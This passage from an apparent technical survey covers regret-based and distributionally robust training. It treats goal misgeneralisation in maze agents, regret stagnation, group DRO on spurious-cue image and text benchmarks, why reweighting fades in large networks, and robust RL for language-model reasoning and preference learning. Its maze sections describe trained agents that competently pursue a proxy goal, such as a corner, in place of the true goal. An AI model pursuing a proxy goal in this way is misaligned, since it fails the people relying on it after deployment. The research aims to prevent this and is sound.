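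Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, meaning that the cheese is not in the corner, and going to the corner in those mazes lowers the return by 0.9. Suppose also that training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A corner-seeking mouse is 0.009 below the best average return in training, so training can stop with this mouse. After deployment, its average return falls short by 0.9 if the cheese is never in the corner, and by 0.45 if the cheese is elsewhere half the time.

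The theorem shows only that such a policy is an acceptable outcome of average training. Whether training produces it depends on which solutions the network learns most easily.

The theorem about regret is that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of the best return under any distribution over the task space. This holds because the agent can observe which task it faces, so a single policy could act optimally in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every task, and therefore on average over any mix of tasks. In the example, the mouse would lose at most 0.01 in use instead of 0.9.

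This theorem applies to policies that fail through incompetence as well as those that pursue the wrong goal, because its proof never uses the proxy goal. If the adversary is imperfect and can only find tasks within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every distribution is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

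The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the same ε is much harder to achieve for worst-case regret than for average return. Regret is never negative, so a policy within ε of the best average return has a mean regret of at most $\varepsilon/a$ over the distinguishing training tasks. With $a=0.01$, average training would have to come within 0.0001 of the optimum to guarantee a mean of at most 0.01. CVaR applied to regret would be a compromise between the average and the worst case, the only two options Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider. If α is no larger than $a$, the group bound derived earlier implies that the mean regret over the distinguishing tasks, weighted by their training proportions, is at most the CVaR. Regret on an individual task can still be higher.

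### Mice, cheese and keys

They tested both kinds of training in three small mazes where the agent sees the whole layout. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing mazes that average training needed to learn the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing mazes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese outside the corner | 10% |
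| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

The researchers varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They compared average training, which drew new mazes from this fixed mixture, with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ (robust prioritised level replay) samples mazes from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored mazes, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could create more distinguishing mazes from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

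Each method used one of two regret estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's latest average return on a maze from the highest return achieved on it. The other replaces the highest return with the exact optimal return, which a graph algorithm can compute for mazes this small.

When agents trained for average performance failed on distinguishing mazes, they still did well on ordinary ones and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. The regret-based methods usually trained on a far higher share of distinguishing mazes than the original mixture contained. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods learned the true goal when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the mixture. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments, down to one distinguishing maze in 100,000.

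The other versions failed once distinguishing mazes became too rare, and PLR⊥ with the practical estimate was the least robust. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with that estimate did worse than average training. A distinguishing maze there has few chests, so the agent rarely reaches a high return by chance. The highest return so far then underestimates what is possible, so the maze's estimated regret is low. Even agents that did well overall sometimes failed at particular cheese positions.

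Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the agent also has to run on mazes it does not train on, but the extra time alone does not explain the results. When distinguishing mazes were very rare in Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of average training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. When the share of distinguishing mazes was 0.1%, longer training gradually corrected the goal, which fits the theorem, since more training should reduce ε.

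When distinguishing mazes are rare, the agent can learn a wrong goal, but whether it does depends partly on how the observation encodes the maze. In the main experiments the observation encoded the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one, which makes the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had a single channel, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related influence, the agent's training history. It trains agents on one goal object, or on two in sequence, and examines how to predict what they will pursue in unfamiliar environments.

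Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the return, which turns the same algorithms into worst-case return training. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they so often trained on mazes without any reward to learn from. The experiment therefore mainly shows incompetence, but a theorem in the paper shows that an exactly optimal worst-case policy may also pursue a proxy goal. Such a policy only has to match the return available on the least rewarding task, so if that return is zero, any behaviour on other tasks is good enough.

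### What the guarantee assumes

The regret theorem requires the reward to be correct in the distinguishing tasks, because regret-based training increases the influence of whatever reward those tasks have. The adversary must also be able to reach those tasks. PLR⊥ cannot store a maze that the training distribution never produces, so it failed when the share of distinguishing mazes was exactly zero. ACCEL succeeded at zero once it was allowed to move the cheese out of the corner or separate it from the dish. The designers had indirectly supplied the missing tasks by permitting those changes.

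*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal in a setting outside training. This can happen when two goals have the same optimal policies in every setting that training can reach, but pursuing the wrong one has very bad results in the outside setting. Better optimisation doesn't help, because both goals fit the training tasks perfectly.

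Agents sometimes do better than the theory guarantees. When distinguishing mazes had cheese only in a small region around the corner, regret-based training still produced some agents that found cheese throughout the maze, while average training did not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary is better at finding or constructing rare tasks with high regret. This is plausible for tasks within the space the designers provide, but a stronger adversary cannot search outside that space, and it still needs a reliable estimate of what the agent could have achieved.

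### When learning stalls

The proof that worst-case regret can be zero relies on the agent seeing which task it faces. An agent that has to infer its task may have regret that no policy can remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1, and going the wrong way earns −1. The best policy for the pair chooses a side at random, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

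Suppose the other tasks are ordinary mazes that give a reward of at most 0.9 for success and nothing for failure. Regret on these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so an agent that fails all of them satisfies minimax regret just as well as one that solves them all. The adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and rarely or never presents the ordinary mazes, where the agent could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

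To extend their theorem to agents that cannot see the task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound. The term is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret on the tasks in use. If only ordinary mazes occur in use, this term is 1 − 0 = 1. The agent can lose at most 0.9 on those mazes, so the guarantee rules nothing out for them. This matters for meta-learning, where agents usually have to infer their task.

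Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of minimax-regret problems. After solving the original one, they fix the agent's behaviour for every history it could experience in the tasks the adversary chose. They then remove those tasks and minimise the worst regret over the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only for other histories. They repeat this until no tasks remain. The worst-case regret never rises above that of the original solution, and each round lowers the worst regret over the remaining tasks or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the agent keeps choosing at random in the T-mazes while it learns to solve the ordinary mazes.

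ReMiDi was tested in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some tasks the agent sees which lever is correct and earns 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling another. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden has an expected return of about −9.7, a regret of 19.7, while regret when the answer is visible is at most 2. PLR⊥ with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on tasks with hidden answers and performed poorly even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi did equally well on hidden answers and pulled the correct lever every time it was visible.

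Simulated robots showed the same pattern. The adversary could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required an arbitrary action the robot could not observe. After training with PLR⊥, a four-legged robot had a walking return of −50, compared with 257 after ReMiDi. A one-legged hopper had a return of 67 after PLR⊥ and 193 after ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In a variant where the adversary could blindfold the agent, PLR⊥ trained almost exclusively on blindfolded mazes and still solved many ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi also requires information about which histories could occur in which tasks. The researchers could compute this exactly in their environments, but that would be hard for a complex simulator.

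### Estimating the best achievable return

According to Beukman and colleagues, stagnation has been less of a problem partly because practical regret estimates are inaccurate, so it may become more common as the estimates improve. Computing exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy for each task, which is infeasible in complex environments, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes.

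The highest return so far can be too low, as in Keys and Chests, where the agent had never played well enough, or too high, when returns depend on luck. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a task returns 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. The highest return soon reaches 1 while the average stays near 0.5, so the task keeps appearing to have a regret of 0.5, although its true regret is zero. PAIRED's estimate has the same bias because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average.

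*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging tasks, and that the problem worsens as environments grow. It proposes a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a task generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a task. In the paper's experiments, the new estimate outperformed existing ones, and using it with the generator had the clearest advantage in larger environments.

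Estimation errors can also feed back into training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the choice of tasks determines what the agent experiences, and how the agent's behaviour then determines the information available for choosing the next tasks. A hard task whose regret is underestimated can therefore stay neglected, as in DRATS when the agent is stuck.

One alternative that doesn't require the best achievable return is learnability. *Dreaming in Code* uses it to select tasks, favouring those the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. A common score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so impossible tasks and tasks the agent has mastered both score zero. But a mouse that always goes to the corner also has a success rate of zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so that maze would score zero too, whereas exact regret would give it high priority.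 Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in the context of goal misgeneralisation. Learnability might still help if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by chance.

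## Why reweighting can have no effect in large neural networks

An objective based on either loss or regret affects the agent by changing how much each training task counts, but this does not always change what a neural network learns. The clearest evidence comes from image and text classifiers, where reweighting applies to examples or groups of examples instead of tasks. If a classifier is large enough to fit every training example, training it for the worst group can give much the same result as training it for the average.

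### Misleading cues in three datasets

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using three datasets in which an easily learned cue usually predicts the label but has nothing to do with what the label means.

| Dataset | Problem | Misleading cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
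| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain a negation |

Each combination of label and cue forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, an early language model. The first figure in each cell below is the worst-group test accuracy after average training, and the second is the worst-group test accuracy after group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss.

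| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI in this case, though it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. It helped greatly once the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues prevented a full fit by stopping training after a few passes through the data, or by raising the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA.

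The stricter settings made average training worse on rare groups. A network that cannot fit every example will make some errors, and average training leaves them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, average training's training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 100% to 35.7%. Comparing the two figures in a single table cell therefore exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. When the researchers tuned the settings separately for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points respectively.

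### Nothing left to reweight

With weight $q_i$ on example $i$ and loss $\ell_i$, each training step follows the gradient

$$\sum_i q_i\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta).$$

Once the network fits an example, the gradient of its loss, $\nabla_\theta\ell_i$, is close to zero, and multiplying it by a larger weight changes little. When the network fits every training example, the mean loss and the worst-group loss on the training data are both close to zero, so any perfect fit is nearly optimal for either objective.

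Networks that fit the training data perfectly can still perform differently on new data. For example, a network could classify most birds by their background and memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. It would make no training errors but would still misclassify new waterbirds on land.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. At $C=2$, the best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 images, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. Training then keeps improving the small group after its training loss has fallen below that of the others. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose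 from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 1.1 points.

Fixed weights had already shown the same weakness. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 had a strong effect early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. For most ratios, the final classifier was indistinguishable from one trained without weights. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

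### Why the weights drop out

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of reweighting fades in terms of the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, which covers most forms of DRO.

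The simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. Suppose there are two training inputs, $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with target 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with target 0, and that training starts from zero. The parameters then always have the form $ax_1+bx_2$, and a perfect fit requires

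$$2a+b=1,\qquad a+2b=0.$$

The only solution is $a=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$. The example weights do not appear in these equations, so a learner that weights the first example a hundred times as heavily takes a different path to the same parameters and makes the same prediction of 1/3 for the new input $(0,0,1)$.

For classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier does not depend on the weights either. The table lists the main results and their conditions. All the results assume that training continues indefinitely.

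| Model | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | No training input is a combination of the others; training loss goes to zero | Same parameters as average training |
| Very wide network, regression | Every weight settles at a positive value; small learning rate; smooth activation functions; last layer starts at zero | Predictions approach those of average training as the width grows |
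| Linear classifier | No training input is a combination of the others; every weight settles at a positive value; small learning rate | Same maximum-margin direction as average training |
| Very wide network, classification | As for the wide regression network, plus a penalty on parameter changes that still allows a very low training loss | Same class as the maximum-margin solution of a linearised network, except near its boundary |

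In theory, a weak penalty does little to make reweighting effective. In wide regression networks, if training loss falls below ε, predictions differ from those of unpenalised average training by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty has to worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can have a large effect, which agrees with the results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhai and colleagues also trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters with no penalty or a small one, and to different parameters when the small penalty was made 100 times larger.

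The theory is less reliable for practical networks because they can learn new features. A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, since its parameters barely move from their starting values. The theory also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the rectified linear units in ResNet-50. CVaR gives zero weight to examples outside the tail, so it may not satisfy the condition that every weight settles at a positive value. The linear regression result still applies to CVaR if the training loss goes to zero.

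To address this problem, Zhai and colleagues suggest adding data or starting from a better pretrained network, since both change the solution that training reaches. They also suggest changing the loss function so that small groups get wider margins, or so that the loss on well-classified examples falls more slowly and the weights keep their influence.

### When the loss only counts errors

A different equivalence applies even to classifiers that fit their training data badly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, consider the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains equally from each of them, and the worst-case loss depends only on how many there are. For CVaR, a classifier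 with error rate $e$ has

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{e/\alpha,\ 1\}.$$

As long as the worst-case loss is below 1, a lower error rate means a lower worst-case loss, so the robust objective selects the same classifier as average training. Suppose one classifier makes errors on 10% of examples, spread evenly over the population, and another makes errors on 9%, which are all the members of one minority. At α = 0.2, their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.45, so minimising CVaR selects the classifier that misclassifies the entire minority. If both error rates were above 20%, both CVaRs would be 1 and the objective could not distinguish the classifiers.

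In practice, practitioners train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training can still produce the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, if the model can represent any function and the distribution is known exactly. With limited data and a limited model, they show only that a solution of the robust problem also solves an average-loss problem with a steeper loss function, which is more sensitive to outliers. The resulting classifier can be worse than the ordinary one. On a satellite-image dataset, robust training raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2% to 30.8%.

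These results no longer hold if the adversary has to reweight whole groups, because it then matters which group contains the errors. On a letter-recognition dataset, Hu and colleagues measured the worst-case error under shifts in class proportions. It was 36.6% for training on the average loss, 34.7% for reweighting single examples and 22.5% for reweighting classes. Reweighting classes also increased the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

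DRO over tasks reweights whole tasks, so it resembles the group version. The equivalence does not apply if an agent's task losses are failure rates that vary between 0 and 1, but it does if the agent either always solves or always fails each task, because CVaR over tasks then depends only on how many tasks the agent fails. A designer could avoid this by using a finer measure, such as how close the agent came to finishing.

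### Simple balancing does almost as well

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two much simpler competitors that make the groups equal. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group test accuracies, in per cent. The last column shows how the mean changed when they considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping.

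| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Discarding data | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because most of its sentences contain no negation, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing then discards most of the data to remove a weak misleading cue.

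Discarding data works even when few examples remain. On Waterbirds it leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, and on CelebA about 3% of the photographs. Training takes 5 minutes per epoch (one pass through the data), compared with 39 for group DRO. Removing an example, unlike giving it a small positive weight, changes what the network has to fit, so the effect can persist even when the network fits its training data perfectly. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can lower the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails. Early stopping can have a similar effect under equal sampling, because a network trained for only three epochs on CelebA has been trained on only about 44% of the majority examples.

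The criterion for selecting models mattered more than the training method. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, the four means fell by 10 to 17 points, whereas switching from average training to group DRO gained 7 points. Average training also reached 85.5% on Waterbirds in their study, almost 22 points more than in the tuned comparison of 2019. Their wider search over settings probably explains much of this difference. Group labels may therefore be most useful for deciding which model to keep.

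### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on the same datasets and networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The results therefore provide little evidence about current large models. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists these worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

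| Dataset | Average training | Group DRO | Best method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 69.0 | 72.9 |

Seven years after its publication, group DRO is within 4 points of the best result on each dataset. The main progress has been in needing fewer group labels. The best methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments use them only for a small validation set, while group DRO needs them for every training example. Average training again scores far below the 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA that Idrissi and colleagues obtained with the same method, so the improvement over average training depends heavily on how well researchers tune it.

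Reweighting single examples, which requires no group labels, can have some effect in practice. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), CVaR over single examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and from 46.4% to 58.0% on a harder version. These gains are much smaller than those from group DRO.

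Wrong labels sharply reduce the benefit of group DRO. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, its worst-group accuracy fell to 52.2% on Waterbirds and 54.8% on CelebA, while their own method reached 85.3% and 78.2%. Their method gives more weight to training images that resemble minority-group images in the validation set, so a mislabelled image does not gain weight just because its loss is high. But its weights are fixed and positive, so Zhai and colleagues' theory implies that it could also lose its effect if the network fits all the training data.

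Most methods also lose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changes, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

### What carries over to agents

Experiments in reinforcement learning have shown that task weights can change what an agent learns. In the comparison by Corrado and colleagues, only DRATS, which sampled the Ant task most, made progress on it. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reweighted the updates of three language models towards harder mathematics problems. The share of problems the models solved at least once in eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13%.

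The likely explanation, which these experiments do not test directly, is that the classifiers had a fixed set of examples to memorise, whereas an agent in a simulator usually collects new episodes after each update. The agent's low loss on a training task therefore reflects real skill at that task. If the agent solves every training task, reweighting stops having an effect, but there is then nothing left to improve on those tasks. Hard tasks often stay unsolved for a long time, so their weights continue to influence training. By the same argument, the problem should return for agents that learn from a fixed log of past episodes, because a large network could memorise the log.

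Reweighting can also have no effect on tasks that are too hard. Panaganti and colleagues build on a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward over several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero, and increasing the task's weight changes nothing. With four attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, all four fail 96% of the time. More attempts make a success more likely, which is another reason to sample hard tasks more often, as DRATS does, rather than weight them more heavily.

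Reweighting may again have no effect when an agent meta-learns from few tasks, even with unlimited new episodes. An agent trained on ten kitchens could learn to recognise each one and recall where everything is. Its loss would then be low in all ten, so the average, CVaR and min-max objectives would have almost the same value. None of them would favour an agent that can find its way around an eleventh kitchen. This is an argument by analogy with the classifiers, with whole tasks in place of examples.

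Earlier results are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. RL² did much better on its ten Meta-World training tasks than on new ones, and Task-Robust MAML improved performance on the worst mini-ImageNet training task far more than on the worst new one. But the agents in both experiments still made many errors on their training tasks, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The risk of memorisation should be lower when tasks come from a continuous range, because the agent almost never sees the same task twice.

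Designers can check for the problem by measuring the tail loss on training tasks and held-out tasks during training. If the tail loss is near zero on the training tasks but high on the held-out tasks, a smaller α is unlikely to help. Adding more varied tasks or stopping earlier is more promising, and the results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest choosing when to stop based on performance on the worst held-out tasks instead of average performance.

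## Robust training over prompts and preference groups in language models

In language-model training, designers define tasks by how they group the prompts. A task can be one prompt, all prompts of similar difficulty, a skill with its own dataset, or the preferences of one group of people. The main experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Difficulty groups that change during training

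Panaganti and colleagues group prompts by how often the model currently solves them. They train three Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the algorithm records whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded, then averages this over the last several times the problem came up in training. These averages sort the problems into ten groups, from below 10% to above 90%. A problem changes group only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin, so chance results don't move it back and forth.

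Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO tracks each group's mean training loss and multiplies the group's updates by a weight that grows exponentially with this loss. Using the mean instead of the total keeps a large group from gaining weight through its size alone. Rollout-GDRO instead varies the number of attempts at each problem from 2 to 12, depending on the problem's group, while keeping the average at 4, the same as in ordinary training.

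More attempts make the gradient estimate less noisy. For a given average number of attempts, the noise is lowest when each group's number is proportional to the square root of its gradient variance. Suppose two equally common groups have variances of 9 and 1. With an average of 4 attempts, the best split is 6 and 2, which gives an average variance of (9/6 + 1/2)/2 = 1, compared with 1.25 for an equal split. In the experiments, Rollout-GDRO lowered an estimate of the standard error by 23% to 37% compared with equal allocation.

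The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The baseline is ordinary training with GRPO.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are averages from the best checkpoint of each run. The hardest benchmark at every model size was AIME, a mathematics competition, where mean accuracy over eight attempts rose by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, or about one or two more of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 contests. The only worst-group figures come from a small test of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark, where worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based version of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

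Early in training, Prompt-GDRO's weights favoured groups with higher success rates than the average problem, which Panaganti and colleagues call the learnable frontier. The method therefore didn't simply favour the problems that the model failed most often. Some passages in the paper describe the highest-numbered groups as the hardest, but by the paper's own definition they contain the problems that the model solves most reliably.

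The choice of loss probably explains this. GRPO standardises the rewards for each problem, so the attempts' scores average zero whether the model solves the problem often or never. Just after the model produces the attempts, the loss is therefore zero for every problem, apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It moves away from zero only as further updates on the same attempts change the model. A high loss doesn't mean the model fails often, so Prompt-GDRO is closer to a curriculum than to worst-case training.

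Groups based on current success also make poor targets for a min-max objective. The lowest group always has a success rate below about 10%, because problems leave it once the model improves on them. Progress therefore shrinks the group rather than raising its score. The paper's convergence theorem assumes fixed groups and convex losses, so it doesn't cover problems moving between groups. CVaR over individual problems would avoid the cap on the score, since the mean success rate of the worst tenth can rise.

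### Fixed reasoning tasks

*Multi-Task GRPO* keeps the tasks fixed and reports accuracy on the worst one. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the listed tasks. It measures performance by reward because the GRPO loss can be zero whether the model fails completely or succeeds completely. To keep the weights from collapsing onto one task, its algorithm, MT-GRPO, scores each task by adding a measure of recent improvement to λ times the reward, then increases the weights of tasks with low scores. A large λ favours the task with the lowest reward, while a small λ favours tasks that are improving slowly.

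MT-GRPO also corrects for prompts that produce no gradient because all attempts receive the same reward. Suppose two tasks should each supply half of a batch, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second have no gradient. Without those prompts, the first task supplies only a fifth of the useful data. MT-GRPO therefore draws extra prompts to make up for those it expects to discard, here 5 times as many from the first task and 1.25 times as many from the second. It keeps drawing until the useful prompts match the intended weights or it reaches a limit.

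The main test used a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on three kinds of puzzle at three difficulty levels, for nine tasks in total. With λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts that give no gradient and draws new ones. Raising λ improved accuracy on the worst task but reduced average accuracy. On a mixture of mathematics, science questions and abstract puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 25.0% on its worst task in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO.

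A prompt with a wrong answer key usually produces no gradient, because every attempt fails. The filter removes the prompt from the batch, but the failures still lower the task's measured reward. A task with many such prompts would gain weight, and the sampler would draw more of them to replace those it discards. *Multi-Task GRPO* states that reliable reweighting requires checkable rewards. Its robustness extends only to tasks in the training mixture. Neither this study nor that of Panaganti and colleagues tested agents that act over many steps.

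### Shifts in preference data

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, have no automatic check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead asks people to compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, with the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ on prompt $x$ given by

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

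The language model is then trained to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its loss on one comparison is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how much more strongly the new model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, made the reward model's loss, the final policy's reward and the DPO loss robust to shifts in the prompt distribution. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the training data, which means that the adversary can move a share ρ of the probability. It does most damage by taking this share from the examples with the lowest loss and giving it to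 the one with the highest. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}+\rho\,\max L .$$

For policy A in the ten-task example, ρ = 0.2 raises the weight on task 10 from 0.1 to 0.3 and the expected loss from 1.9 to 3.7. The algorithm applies the same rule within each batch, so at ρ = 0.2 the comparison with the highest loss always receives more than a fifth of the weight. If the annotator mislabelled that comparison, the error strongly influences the update.

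The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons that differ from the training data. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| ρ | All categories | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

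At ρ = 0.2, the overall gain of 0.6 points was about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but accuracy fell on difficult chat, the weakest category. Larger values of ρ made training unreliable. At ρ = 0.4, one run scored at least 71% on all seven reasoning subsets, but the five-run mean for reasoning was 52.1%.

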